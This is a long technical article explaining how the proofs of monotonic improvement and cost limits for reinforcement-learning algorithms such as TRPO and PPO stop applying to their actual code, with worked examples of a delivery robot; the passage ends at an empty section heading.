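# How Implementation Approximations Void the Safety Guarantees of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms

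## What a guarantee promises and where code departs from it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. The method has produced robot controllers and superhuman Go players, and is now a standard stage in training large language models. Trials on a real machine can do damage, so researchers have looked for algorithms with a proof, for example, that training never makes the agent worse or that it respects a limit on harm.

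The proof covers an algorithm on paper, and the program that runs usually differs from it. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, describes how researchers generally define an algorithm mathematically, write code that involves many further choices, and seldom spell out how the two correspond.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A *state* is the situation an agent faces, and an *action* is one of the choices open to it. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

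In a simple example, a delivery robot begins every trip at a fork in a corridor. The fork is a state with two actions, taking the short route or the long one. The short route ends the trip at once with a *reward* of 4. The long route gives a reward of 0 on the first step and 10 on the second. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 the 10 counts as 9. The *return* of a trip is the sum of its discounted rewards.

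A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. If the robot's policy picks each route half the time, its *expected return*, the average over many trips, is half of 4 plus half of 9, or 6.5. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state onward, so the fork has a value of 6.5. The *advantage* of an action is the expected return after taking it minus the value of the state, so it is +2.5 for the long route and −2.5 for the short one.

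Now suppose training shifts the policy to 0.6 for the long route and 0.4 for the short. The *probability ratio*, the new probability divided by the old, is 1.2 for the long route and 0.8 for the short. These ratios let an algorithm reuse old data. Weighting each old trip's return by its ratio gives an average of 7.0, exactly what the new policy earns, without the robot driving any new trips.

The trick is exact here only because the robot makes one decision. In a longer task, a changed action leads to different states, and the old data show how often the *old* policy reached them. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) therefore uses a *surrogate objective*, a stand-in for true performance that keeps the old state frequencies. This allows it to be estimated from the old data. The surrogate is accurate near the current policy but can be badly wrong far from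 it. The *trust region* is the set of policies close enough to the current one for the old data to be a fair guide.

"Near" needs a measure of distance between policies, and two are in common use. *Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, here (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1. If the old and new policies drew on the same random numbers, they could disagree on as few as one trip in ten. *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler) averages the logarithm of old probability over new, with the old policy supplying the weights:

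$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6} \approx 0.020.$$

KL divergence is zero when the distributions are equal. Unlike total variation, it has no upper limit, and it generally changes if the two policies swap places. Because proofs tend to need total variation while programs tend to control KL divergence, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) connects the two with Pinsker's inequality, which says that total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. For the robot, the total variation is 0.1 and the upper bound is 0.101. Schulman and colleagues allowed an average KL divergence of 0.01 per update in their experiments, so the robot's shift would have been about twice that limit.

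### Guarantees are conditionals

A *guarantee* is a proved statement that an algorithm has some property whenever listed conditions hold. Some conditions concern the world, which a programmer can do little about. For example, many results require realizability, meaning that the family of functions available to the learner contains the true one. A recent survey, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lists robustness to failures of such assumptions as an open problem, and the tutorial *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that large applications such as robotics may not meet the idealized conditions behind its theorems. Other conditions concern the program, and a programmer could, in principle, meet all of them. For example, the program may have to solve a certain optimization problem exactly or scale its uncertainty by a certain number.

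Four kinds of guarantee matter most for what follows.

- No update lowers expected return. This property is *monotonic improvement*, and Schulman and colleagues proved it for an idealized procedure that knows every advantage exactly.
- The agent respects a cost limit. The designer adds a cost signal separate from the reward, and each policy's expected discounted cost must stay below a fixed number. Achiam and colleagues sought this for every policy along the way, including the half-trained ones.
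- The algorithm tries no unsafe setting, with high probability. The typical use is tuning a controller on a physical machine, where a bad setting could make the machine unstable. The best-known method, SafeOpt, has such a guarantee at a confidence level that the user picks, though *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) points out that it depends on strict assumptions about the unknown safety function.
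- A computed probability is correct to a stated error. Engineers use software called probabilistic model checkers to calculate, say, the chance that a system ever reaches a failure state. The tool is *sound* if the true figure lies within a chosen margin of the reported one, often one part in a thousand. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019), which presents one way of getting there, attaches a telling parenthesis to its claim of soundness: "modulo floating-point and implementation errors".

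Researchers disagree about whether the first of these is a *safety* guarantee. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019), in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, treat it as one. They assume that the reward accounts for all the damage an agent can do, whether lost money or injured people. A lower return then means more danger, so if the first policy is safe and no update lowers the return, every later policy is safe too. A safe final policy would not be enough for them, because return often rises and falls during training, and a robot learning on the factory floor has to run the worse policies along the way.

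Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this confuses doing the task well with doing it safely. A designer who combines both in one reward must choose how much weight to give safety, and cannot check before training that a given weight yields the required level of safety. If the penalty for unsafe behaviour is too small, the agent learns to behave unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Ray and colleagues want safety stated as a separate constraint, which is now the typical approach according to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025).

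Suppose the delivery robot's long route crosses a busy hall where it bumps into someone on one trip in a hundred, and the reward ignores these collisions. The update above raises expected return from 6.5 to 7.0, so monotonic improvement holds, but it also raises collisions by a fifth. Papini and colleagues are right given their assumption, but few reward functions for real machines are likely to meet it. The improvement theorem still matters to people who side with Ray and colleagues, because Achiam and colleagues derive their cost limit from the same kind of inequality, with cost in place of reward.

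### From theorem to running program

Between a theorem and a program there are roughly six steps, and the guarantee can drop out at any of them.

1. Authors relax the problem into one a computer can handle. The theorem of Schulman and colleagues involves the largest KL divergence at any state; their program limits the average over states.
2. Sample averages take the place of exact expectations. For a simulated swimming robot, one version of the same program estimated each update from 50 simulated runs.
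3. An iterative solver stops before it reaches the exact answer, which makes it a *truncated solver*. Schulman and colleagues ran ten rounds of the conjugate gradient method, a step-by-step way of solving large systems of linear equations.
4. Convenient constants replace the proved ones. The proof for SafeOpt requires a particular multiplier on the model's uncertainty, and Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that, as far as they know, all earlier implementations used a heuristic instead, usually the number 2.
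5. Programmers add *code-level optimizations*, changes to the algorithm that appear only in the code or that the paper mentions as minor details. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, count nine in the standard code for Proximal Policy Optimization, a popular successor to the 2015 method. One of them clips every reward to a preset range such as −10 to 10.
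6. Arithmetic and serving software intervene when the program runs. Hartmanns (2021), in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, gives a small model whose true answer is ½ + 10⁻¹⁸. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic rounds this to 0.5, and leading tools can then wrongly confirm that the probability is at most one half.

Some of these steps are much easier to notice than others. Schulman and colleagues describe the relaxed problem and the truncated solver in their paper. Code-level optimizations may be visible only in the source code, even though they can change what the agent is learning to do. For example, Castro notes that the usual clipping of Atari rewards to between −1 and 1 prevents an agent from distinguishing a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000.

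The algorithm designer may not see the last step at all. When companies train language models by reinforcement learning, one piece of software generates the text and another computes the updates. Both hold the same network weights, so the training ought to be *on-policy*, meaning that it uses only data generated by the policy being updated. Yet in an example from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the generating software continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training software, on identical weights, ranked a colon and a line break first. Besides numerical differences, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, list as causes out-of-date weights, altered sampling settings, text that splits into different tokens when the software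 converts it back, and the filtering of responses by their reward.

Small arithmetic errors can have serious consequences. Hartmanns gives the example of an American Patriot missile battery that kept time by multiplying its clock by a rounded value of one tenth. After 100 hours of continuous running, the accumulated error misplaced an incoming Scud by more than half a kilometre. The battery failed to intercept it, and 28 people died.

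Speed is the most common reason for departing from the proof. Achiam and colleagues say that their guaranteed update would take steps too small to be practical, and Hartmanns notes that exact fractions would take too much time and memory on large models. More recently, in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Vignola, Lee and colleagues also replace a worst case over all the ways a system might behave, which nobody can compute, with a finite set of samples. They prove safety with high probability under regularity conditions, then extend the method to ensembles of neural networks for larger problems. Anyone relying on the neural network version would need to check whether those conditions still hold.

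### Void, vacuous and violated

A guarantee is *void* for a program when the running code fails to meet one of its conditions. The guaranteed property may still hold, so a void guarantee doesn't show that the program is unsafe, but the theorem can no longer be cited as proof of the property. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that their program departs from the theory, and report that it still "tends to give monotonic improvement". This is an experimental finding about the tasks they tried, and it deserves the same weight as any other.

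A *vacuous* bound has a different defect. It is true, and all its conditions may hold, but it permits every possible outcome. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of a guarantee that an image classifier will err less than 500% of the time. A bound on an error rate is informative only when it is below 1 (100%), the threshold that *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) uses.

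In reinforcement learning one has to put the numbers in to find out. Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact update of their relaxed problem can overshoot the cost limit by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where δ is the size of the trust region and ε is the largest change in expected cost, at any single state, from letting the new policy choose one action before the old one takes over again. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 this comes to 1,400ε. If the agent can incur a cost of at most 1 per step, its total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound excludes nothing once ε reaches about 0.07.

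Some authors accept this and use such bounds differently. *SafeExplorer* (2026) contains a theorem with a leading constant of about 200,000, and uses the inequality to identify which quantity to reduce rather than to calculate a numerical limit. This is a reasonable use of a loose bound, but it guides designers without giving users any assurance.

A property is *violated* when the bad event happens. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports simulations in which SafeOpt with a heuristic constant tried unsafe settings in 2,862 of 10,000 runs, so the guarantee was void and the property was violated too. The paper acknowledges that other groups had used heuristic constants successfully on their own problems. A violation does not always show that something went wrong with the proof. A guarantee at 99% confidence allows one bad run in a hundred, but if a guarantee has no probability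 attached, a single violation shows that some condition failed.

Benchmark scores are a poor way to tell which of these situations applies. Engstrom and colleagues note that final rewards do not directly show whether an algorithm kept its policies inside a trust region, so they had to measure the divergence between successive policies during training.

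## Trust region policy optimization: a proof of steady improvement and the algorithm that replaced it

The 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues contains two algorithms. One has a proof that no update lowers expected return, but its steps are too small to be useful. The other, TRPO, is the one they ran on simulated robots and Atari games, and the proof does not cover it. Both start by predicting how well a new policy will do before it is run.

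### Predicting the return of a new policy

Write η(π) for the expected return of a policy π. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an exact formula for the difference between two policies, the *performance-difference identity*. In the notation of the 2015 paper, for an old policy π and a new policy π′,

$$\eta(\pi') = \eta(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_{\pi'}(s)\sum_a \pi'(a\mid s)\,A_\pi(s,a).$$

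Here ρ(s) is the expected number of visits to state s, with later visits discounted, and A is the advantage under the old policy. So the gain from switching policies is the expected discounted sum of these advantages over the actions the new policy takes.

The proof adds up the discounted advantages along a trajectory. An action's advantage is, on average, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. In the sum, the value of every state after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. This leaves the trajectory's return minus the value of its starting state, which is the gain.

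The surrogate objective is the same formula with the old policy's visit counts in place of the new policy's, which nobody has yet:

$$L_\pi(\pi') = \eta(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_{\pi}(s)\sum_a \pi'(a\mid s)\,A_\pi(s,a).$$

A change to the delivery robot's task shows how much this matters. The short route now earns nothing, and the long route leads to a second fork, where one door earns 10 and the other earns nothing. The old policy picks each option half the time at both forks. With γ = 0.9, its expected return is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.25.

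Suppose a new policy takes the long route and the good door with probability 0.6 each. Its true return is 3.24, but the surrogate predicts 3.15 because it is still calculated as if the robot reached the second fork on half of its trips. If both probabilities rise only to 0.55, the error falls from 0.09 to about 0.02. Halving the change cuts the error to a quarter because an error requires two differences between the policies, one that changes where the robot ends up and another in what it does there.

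For a small enough change, then, a step that raises the surrogate also raises the true return. A guarantee has to say how small.

### The improvement bound

Kakade and Langford answered this for *mixture policies*. At every step, the new policy follows the old one with probability 1 − α and some other policy with probability α. Schulman and colleagues restate the result, slightly loosened, as

$$\eta(\pi_\alpha) \ge L_\pi(\pi_\alpha) - \frac{2\gamma\epsilon\,\alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

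Here π_α is the mixture, π is the old policy, and ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the other policy's average advantage. The predicted gain is proportional to α and the subtracted term to α², so if the predicted gain is positive, some small α is guaranteed to improve the policy.

Mixtures are awkward with neural networks because each update adds another policy. After 200 updates, a program would have to keep 201 networks and choose among them at every step. The main theorem of the 2015 paper therefore extends the bound to any pair of policies, with α redefined as the largest total variation distance between them at any state and ε as the largest absolute advantage of any action. The proof has four steps.

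1. Give both policies the same random numbers. At any state, they can then be made to choose different actions with probability at most α.
2. The old policy's average advantage is zero at every state, by definition. The new policy's average can differ from zero only where the two disagree, so its size is at most 2αε.
3. Until the first disagreement, both policies visit the same states and the surrogate makes no error. The chance of any disagreement before step t is at most 1 − (1 − α)^t.
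4. The error at step t is therefore at most 4εα(1 − (1 − α)^t). The discounted sum over all steps is at most 4εγα²/(1 − γ)².

Finally, the squared total variation distance never exceeds the KL divergence, so one can replace α² with the largest KL divergence at any state:

$$\eta(\pi') \ge L_\pi(\pi') - C\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}(\pi,\pi'), \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The right-hand side, M, is called the *penalized surrogate*. At the old policy, M equals the true return, because the surrogate is exact there and the divergence is zero. The algorithm moves to the policy with the highest M, so M is at least as high at the new policy as at the old one. Since the true return is never below M, the new policy's true return is at least as high as the old policy's. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this a minorization-maximization algorithm, meaning that it repeatedly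 maximizes a lower bound that equals the true objective at the current policy.

The argument holds for any update that doesn't lower M, even one that doesn't maximize it. Stopping a solver early would therefore do no harm by itself, as long as the program could compute M and check that it hadn't fallen.

### What the bound permits in numbers

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, which is modest because an advantage could be close to 100. Then C = 4 × 0.99 / 0.01² = 39,600. An update with a worst-state KL divergence of 0.01 therefore has a penalty of 396, while no policy can have a return above 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The bound still holds for this update, but it doesn't rule out any possible return.

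Some of the penalty comes from loose algebra. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) states Pinsker's inequality with a factor of one half that the 2015 derivation leaves out, and restoring it reduces the penalty to 198. The last line of step 4 is also looser than it needs to be. The line before it in the published proof gives a penalty of about 36 instead of 396, and the bound is then no longer vacuous.

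Even this tighter bound can't certify the update. If the policies differ by at most α at every state, step 2 limits the surrogate's predicted gain to 2αε/(1 − γ). When α = 0.1, that limit is 20, which is less than the error of 36. The tighter bound can certify an improvement only when α is below (1 − γ)/γ, about 0.01, because only then can the gain exceed the error. An agent with γ = 0.99 looks roughly 100 steps ahead, so the proof covers only updates that change about one decision or fewer in those 100 steps.

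A very simple task shows how much the guarantee slows training. The agent stays in one state and chooses between two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. The surrogate is exact here because the agent's actions never change the state. Yet the first guaranteed update raises the probability of the better action only from 0.5 to about 0.501. Reaching 0.99 takes about 1,550 updates, even with C recalculated each time. It takes ten updates if each one goes all the way to a KL divergence of 0.01.

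Schulman and colleagues dropped the penalty because, they wrote, the theoretical coefficient would make the steps very small. Ten years later, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) reports the same problem with the theoretical step limits for a related family of algorithms.

### From the proof to the program

The first substitution replaces the penalty with a fixed limit, so the program maximizes the surrogate while keeping the KL divergence at or below δ = 0.01. Schulman and colleagues say they did this because they found it hard to choose a smaller penalty that worked reliably, and their results support this explanation. The natural gradient method, an older algorithm that amounts to using a fixed penalty, did well on the two easier control tasks but never learned to make the simulated hopper or walker move forward, even with the best step size from a sweep.

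Replacing the penalty with a fixed limit voids the guarantee, even before any sampling or approximate solving. The penalty subtracted the possible error from each update's predicted gain. With a fixed limit, an update with a predicted gain of 0.1 is acceptable even though the bound allows an error of 396. Achiam and colleagues later proved a limit on how much return such a step can lose, which is a weaker guarantee than never losing any.

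The second substitution replaces a limit on the KL divergence at every state with a limit on its average over the states that the old policy visits. TRPO does this because a limit at every state would mean one constraint per state, far too many to solve for. An average of 0.01 allows a divergence of 10 on one visit in a thousand, which is enough to practically rule out an action that the old policy chose half the time. If the delivery robot is at the top of a staircase on one visit in a thousand, its behaviour there could change completely within the limit.

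"Trust Region Policy Optimization" (2015) tests this substitution on cart-pole, a task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. The version with the worst-state limit learned somewhat more slowly than the version with the average, and the paper concludes that the two limits have a similar effect. Cart-pole was the only task on which the worst case could be computed, and the policy had just six parameters. The comparison was about speed of learning, so it provides little evidence about behaviour in rare states.

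Third, the theorem requires exact advantages, but the program estimates them from simulated runs. The 2015 paper describes two methods. The "single path" method runs the policy from start to finish and credits each action with the discounted rewards that followed. The "vine" method returns the simulator to a chosen state and tries several actions from it, which gives much less noisy estimates but is rarely possible outside a simulator. With either method, an unlucky sample can make a bad action look good. Schulman and colleagues say they ignore this error for simplicity, and that Kakade and Langford's treatment of it would also apply.

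Kakade and Langford's algorithm estimates the gain from each candidate update to a set accuracy and stops once the estimate is too small to trust. With a probability the user chooses, every update then improves the policy. But for two actions, 95% confidence and an accuracy of a tenth of the maximum reward, their formula requires well over 100,000 simulated runs per update, whereas TRPO used 50 for the swimming robot. Their guarantee also concerns the return from starting states that the designer selects, which may not be where the agent starts in practice. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), there is still no version of their method for neural networks and similar approximations that guarantees improvement at each step.

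The fourth substitution concerns the solver. Even the simplified problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so TRPO replaces the surrogate with a straight-line approximation and the KL divergence with a quadratic one:

$$\text{maximize } g^{\top}x \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}x^{\top}A\,x \le \delta,$$

where x is the change in the network's parameters, g is the gradient of the surrogate and A is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction. The best direction is the solution s of the linear system As = g. The program then stretches s until it reaches the quadratic limit, which means multiplying it by √(2δ / sᵀAs).

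For the Atari network, with 33,500 parameters, A would have more than a billion entries. The conjugate gradient method avoids writing A down, because it only needs to multiply A by one vector at a time. Each round moves to the best point along a new direction, chosen so that the move doesn't undo earlier progress. With exact arithmetic, a system of n equations takes at most n rounds. TRPO stopped after ten, although the hopper's network had 4,806 parameters. Schulman and colleagues found that more rounds did not speed up learning, and that they could estimate A from a tenth of the data. Programmers usually also add *damping*, a small multiple of the identity matrix, to A. This stabilizes the calculation, but the program then solves a slightly different system.

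Truncating the solver is probably the least harmful part of the substitution, since the solver only proposes a direction and a later check can reject the step. The straight-line approximation has a larger effect. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, point out that a straight line has no peak, so the solution always lies on the edge of the trust region. The program therefore attempts the largest step allowed, while the theory favours small ones. They add that in many robot control tasks the gradient of the true return may not exist, because the return can vary so jaggedly with the network's parameters that it is not smooth at any scale.

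### What line search can and cannot check

The last stage is line search. The program starts with the full proposed step and uses the data it has already collected to check that the estimated surrogate has increased and that the estimated average KL divergence is within δ. If either check fails, it shrinks the step and tries again. Both checks estimate the surrogate and the divergence directly rather than using their linear and quadratic approximations, so they catch steps for which those approximations were poor. According to Schulman and colleagues, TRPO without line search occasionally takes a large step that ruins the policy.

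Neither test involves running the new policy, so line search cannot detect a fall in true return. It also cannot detect a drastic change in the policy at a state missing from the data. The same advantage estimates are used to compute the step and to test it, so errors in them affect both. Line search also does not check whether the predicted gain is larger than the penalty, which is the one comparison the proof depends on.

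The two-fork task shows that this last omission matters even with perfect data. Suppose the robot's policy has a single adjustable parameter, and raising it makes the long route more likely and the good door slightly less likely. At one setting, the probability of the long route rises from 0.5 to 0.56, and that of the good door falls from 0.5 to 0.445. The KL divergence is below 0.01 at both forks, and the surrogate rises from 2.25 to 2.27, so line search accepts the step. But the true return falls from 2.25 to 2.24 (0.9 × 0.56 × 0.445 × 10).

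A smaller step in the same direction would have raised the return, so only the step's length was wrong. The drop in return here is tiny, and a policy with separate parameters for the two forks would have avoided it. But a neural network shares its parameters across states, so a change that helps in one state often hurts in another.

### What the running algorithms did

In the original experiments, TRPO learned to swim, hop and walk in simulation from simple reward functions, and it found the best solutions of all the methods compared on these three tasks and on cart-pole. The claim that it "tends to give monotonic improvement" rests on learning curves that average five runs of each algorithm. These curves are weak evidence that each update improves the policy, because an average can rise smoothly while individual runs go up and down. The Atari results come from only one run of each version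 per game.

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018, revised 2020), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues examined each component of TRPO and similar algorithms separately to see whether the algorithms work for the reasons the theory gives.

They first estimated the gradient, the direction in which the program adjusts the network, from about 2,000 samples, a typical number for one update in common implementations. They compared this estimate with a reference gradient estimated from about one million samples and found that the two were poorly correlated. In some cases the correlation was zero or negative, so the smaller estimate carried no useful information or pointed the wrong way.

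Next they examined the value network, a second neural network that predicts the value of each state and helps estimate advantages. Its predictions were off by about 50%. They also compared the surrogate with the true reward for policies around the current one, and found steps in standard benchmark tasks that raised the surrogate but lowered the true reward. Line search accepts such steps, as in the two-fork example.

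The first two findings, on poor gradient and value estimates, apply less directly to the 2015 experiments. Schulman and colleagues used 50,000 simulated steps per update for the swimmer and a million for the hopper and walker, 25 to 500 times as many as the later experiments. Their single path method also took its estimates from the rewards that followed each action, with no value network. The two findings therefore describe how people later ran these algorithms, with far less data per update. The mismatch between surrogate and true reward is more troubling for TRPO itself, because more data would improve the estimate of the surrogate but not how well the surrogate tracks the true reward.

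The agents in these experiments still improved, often a great deal. A gradient that is only slightly better than random can add up to real progress over hundreds of updates. "Trust Region Policy Optimization" also openly lists the differences between its theory and its program, including the missing penalty, the use of average KL divergence and the neglected estimation error. Someone who read that list would not have expected the theorem to hold for the code.

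But the reply defends TRPO as a method that works, and the theorem was supposed to explain *why* it works. Wang and colleagues suggest that better value estimates explain it instead. In the software libraries they examined, TRPO updates its value network between 5 and 80 times for each batch of data, while the basic policy gradient method does so once. They tested the basic method with more value updates and no trust region, comparing it with Proximal Policy Optimization, which replaces TRPO's KL limit with a clipping rule that takes less computation. With 50 or more value updates per batch, the basic method matched Proximal Policy Optimization on three simulated robots and beat it on two more complex ones. They did not run the same comparison against TRPO, and they limit their conclusion to continuous control tasks. Still, if better value estimates account for most of TRPO's success, good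 benchmark results are little evidence that the trust region works as the proof describes.

### Attempts at repair

TRPO also differs from the trust-region algorithms used in numerical optimization. Those algorithms compare the improvement their model predicted with the improvement they got, then enlarge or shrink the region accordingly. TRPO keeps δ fixed and never makes the comparison. Jha, Raghunathan and Romeres (2019), in *Quasi-Newton Trust Region Policy Optimization*, argue that TRPO is therefore a scaled gradient method and lacks the convergence guarantees of real trust-region algorithms. Their replacement uses a quadratic approximation of the surrogate and adjusts the region according to how accurate that approximation is. It learned faster than TRPO on four simulated robots, averaged over three runs each. However, it checks its predictions against the surrogate rather than the true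 return, so it does not narrow the gap between the two, which is where the improvement guarantee fails.

Zhao, Li and Wen (2019) address that gap in *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization*. Their algorithm divides the actual change in return by the change that the surrogate predicted. It accepts the new policy only if this ratio is above a positive threshold, and otherwise shrinks the trust region. With exact returns, no accepted update can make the policy worse, and they prove that the policies improve steadily. The proof applies to the exact version of the algorithm. The practical version estimates returns from samples, so it loosens the test to allow for noise.

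This is the most direct repair, but it makes the guarantee less useful, because measuring a candidate policy's actual return requires running it. In a simulator, this takes only computing time. On a factory floor, the robot would have to try out a worse policy in order to reject it, and the original theorem was attractive because it was supposed to rule out such policies in advance.

The quantities in the original theorem still cannot be computed in practice. *Align and Filter* (2026) notes that a version of ε is hard to evaluate because it is a maximum over every state. *Fibration Policy Optimization*, a paper on training language models, replaces the largest distance over all states with the largest distance in the sample, which leaves out any state that was not sampled.

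Recent papers still cite the 2015 bound as a guarantee for language models. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* describes it as "providing a formal monotonic improvement guarantee". *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) states that raising the surrogate guarantees a better true return as long as the change in policy is "controlled". In the two-fork example, the change met TRPO's own standard for control, but the return fell. The statement is correct only if the predicted gain exceeds the penalty, and as Wang and colleagues observe, nothing in practical training ensures this.

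## Proximal policy optimization: ablation studies of clipping and undocumented code

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) departs further from the 2015 theorem than TRPO does. TRPO checks the average KL divergence of each proposed update, while PPO relies on the shape of its objective to discourage large changes. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) aimed to match TRPO's reliability with a simpler algorithm that takes only ordinary gradient steps. They did not prove an improvement theorem for PPO, so any guarantee has to come from TRPO's theorem, which applies to PPO only if it keeps successive policies close together.

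PPO also reuses its data more. TRPO takes one policy step per batch of data, while PPO makes several passes (*epochs*) over the batch, often ten, with many small gradient steps in each. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that collected the data, so something has to stop it from drifting too far from that earlier policy.

### The clipped objective

PPO tries to limit the probability ratio r of each sampled action. The program maximizes the average over the batch of

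$$\min\bigl(r\,\hat A,\ \operatorname{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\bigr),$$

where Â is the estimated advantage and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. Here ε is a setting that the programmer chooses, usually 0.2. It has nothing to do with the ε in the improvement bound.

At the delivery robot's single fork, the long route has an advantage of +2.5 and a probability of 0.5. Raising the probability to 0.6 gives a ratio of 1.2, so the sample contributes 1.2 × 2.5 = 3. At 0.7, the sample still contributes 3, so raising the probability beyond 0.6 has no benefit.

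The minimum matters when an update goes in the wrong direction. Suppose the probability of the short route, which has an advantage of −2.5, rises to 0.7. The clipped term is −3 and the unclipped term is −3.5, so the minimum is the unclipped term. That term still depends on the ratio, so the gradient pushes the probability back down. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) reports that learning failed on all its simulated robot tasks when the minimum was removed.

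Schulman, Wolski and colleagues call the clipped objective a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's performance. It is pessimistic only relative to the unclipped surrogate, which can itself overestimate that performance. In the two-fork task, the step that lowered the true return had probability ratios between 0.88 and 1.12. Clipping doesn't affect ratios in this range, so PPO's objective would also increase with this step.

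Even perfect clipping would not ensure that updates are small enough for the 2015 theorem to certify. Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022) proved in *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* that if every ratio at every state stays in range, the total variation distance is at most ε. The robot's shift from 0.5 to 0.6 stays in range, but its distance of 0.1 is about ten times the largest that the 2015 theorem can certify when γ = 0.99.

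### Why clipping cannot confine the policy

At the start of an update, the old and new policies are identical and every ratio is 1, so clipping does not affect the first gradient step. The length of that step depends on how steep the surrogate is and on the learning rate. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the policy can therefore end up arbitrarily far from where it started.

Suppose a large first step raises the probability of the robot's long route from 0.5 to 0.9. The ratios are now 1.8 for the long route and 0.2 for the short one. The clipped objective is flat at both values, so both gradients are zero. With no gradient to push the probability higher or bring it back toward 0.5, the policy stays at 0.9 for the rest of the update.

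With a neural network, a ratio can keep growing after its own gradient has vanished, because the other samples in the batch change the same parameters. Wang, He and colleagues proved that if the gradient of the whole batch points in a direction that moves an out-of-range ratio further out, a small enough step will push it further out. In a million samples, they found that this condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task.

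Clipping also ignores the actions that the agent did not take. For example, at a three-way fork, the old policy might go left with probability 0.5 and take each of the other routes with probability 0.25. If the agent went left on the recorded trip, an update could leave the left route at 0.5, cut the middle one to 0.0001 and give the rest to the right. The sampled action's ratio would still be exactly 1, but the KL divergence would be about 1.8, and it grows without limit as the middle route's probability approaches zero. In tasks with continuous states, a batch rarely contains the same state twice, so usually no second sample would restrain the change.

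*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) rewrites clipping as a KL penalty and proves that the clipped objective has the same gradient as a penalized one with a separate coefficient for each sample. The coefficient is zero until the sample meets the clipping condition, then takes exactly the value that cancels the sample's gradient. The two versions produced indistinguishable learning curves on five simulated robots. This equivalence doesn't bring PPO closer to the theorem. The extra term never does more than cancel a sample's gradient, and its coefficient is negative for actions with a positive advantage, so it is not a penalty in the usual sense.

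The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that clipping "is not a hard trust region or a safety guarantee".

### Nine changes in the standard code

Engstrom and colleagues found nine code-level optimizations in the standard implementation of PPO, from OpenAI's Baselines library. If clipping cannot keep the new policy close to the old one, these optimizations may be doing so.

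1. Value clipping limits how far the value network's predictions can usefully move in one update. It uses the same ε as the ratios, although values are in units of reward, so its strictness depends on how large the rewards are.
2. Reward scaling divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards.
3. Orthogonal initialization starts the networks with weight matrices whose rows or columns are perpendicular, scaled differently in each layer.
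4. Learning-rate annealing shrinks the learning rate as training goes on. The code does this only for some tasks.
5. Reward clipping cuts off rewards outside a preset range.
6. Observation normalization shifts and rescales the agent's inputs to have mean 0 and variance 1.
7. Observation clipping cuts off inputs outside a range, usually −10 to 10.
8. Hyperbolic tangent activations put a particular S-shaped function between the layers of both networks.
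9. Gradient clipping shortens the combined gradient of the two networks if its length exceeds 0.5.

Ratio clipping is supposed to limit how far the policy can move, but annealing and gradient clipping also limit this. Reward scaling, like reward clipping, can affect what the agent learns to do. Dividing every reward by one fixed number would leave the best policy unchanged, but the divisor used in reward scaling changes during training.

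Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, found another undocumented choice in the same code that the list omits. The code computes the advantages once per batch and reuses them for every epoch, even as the value network changes. Recomputing them before each epoch worked better.

### What the ablations found

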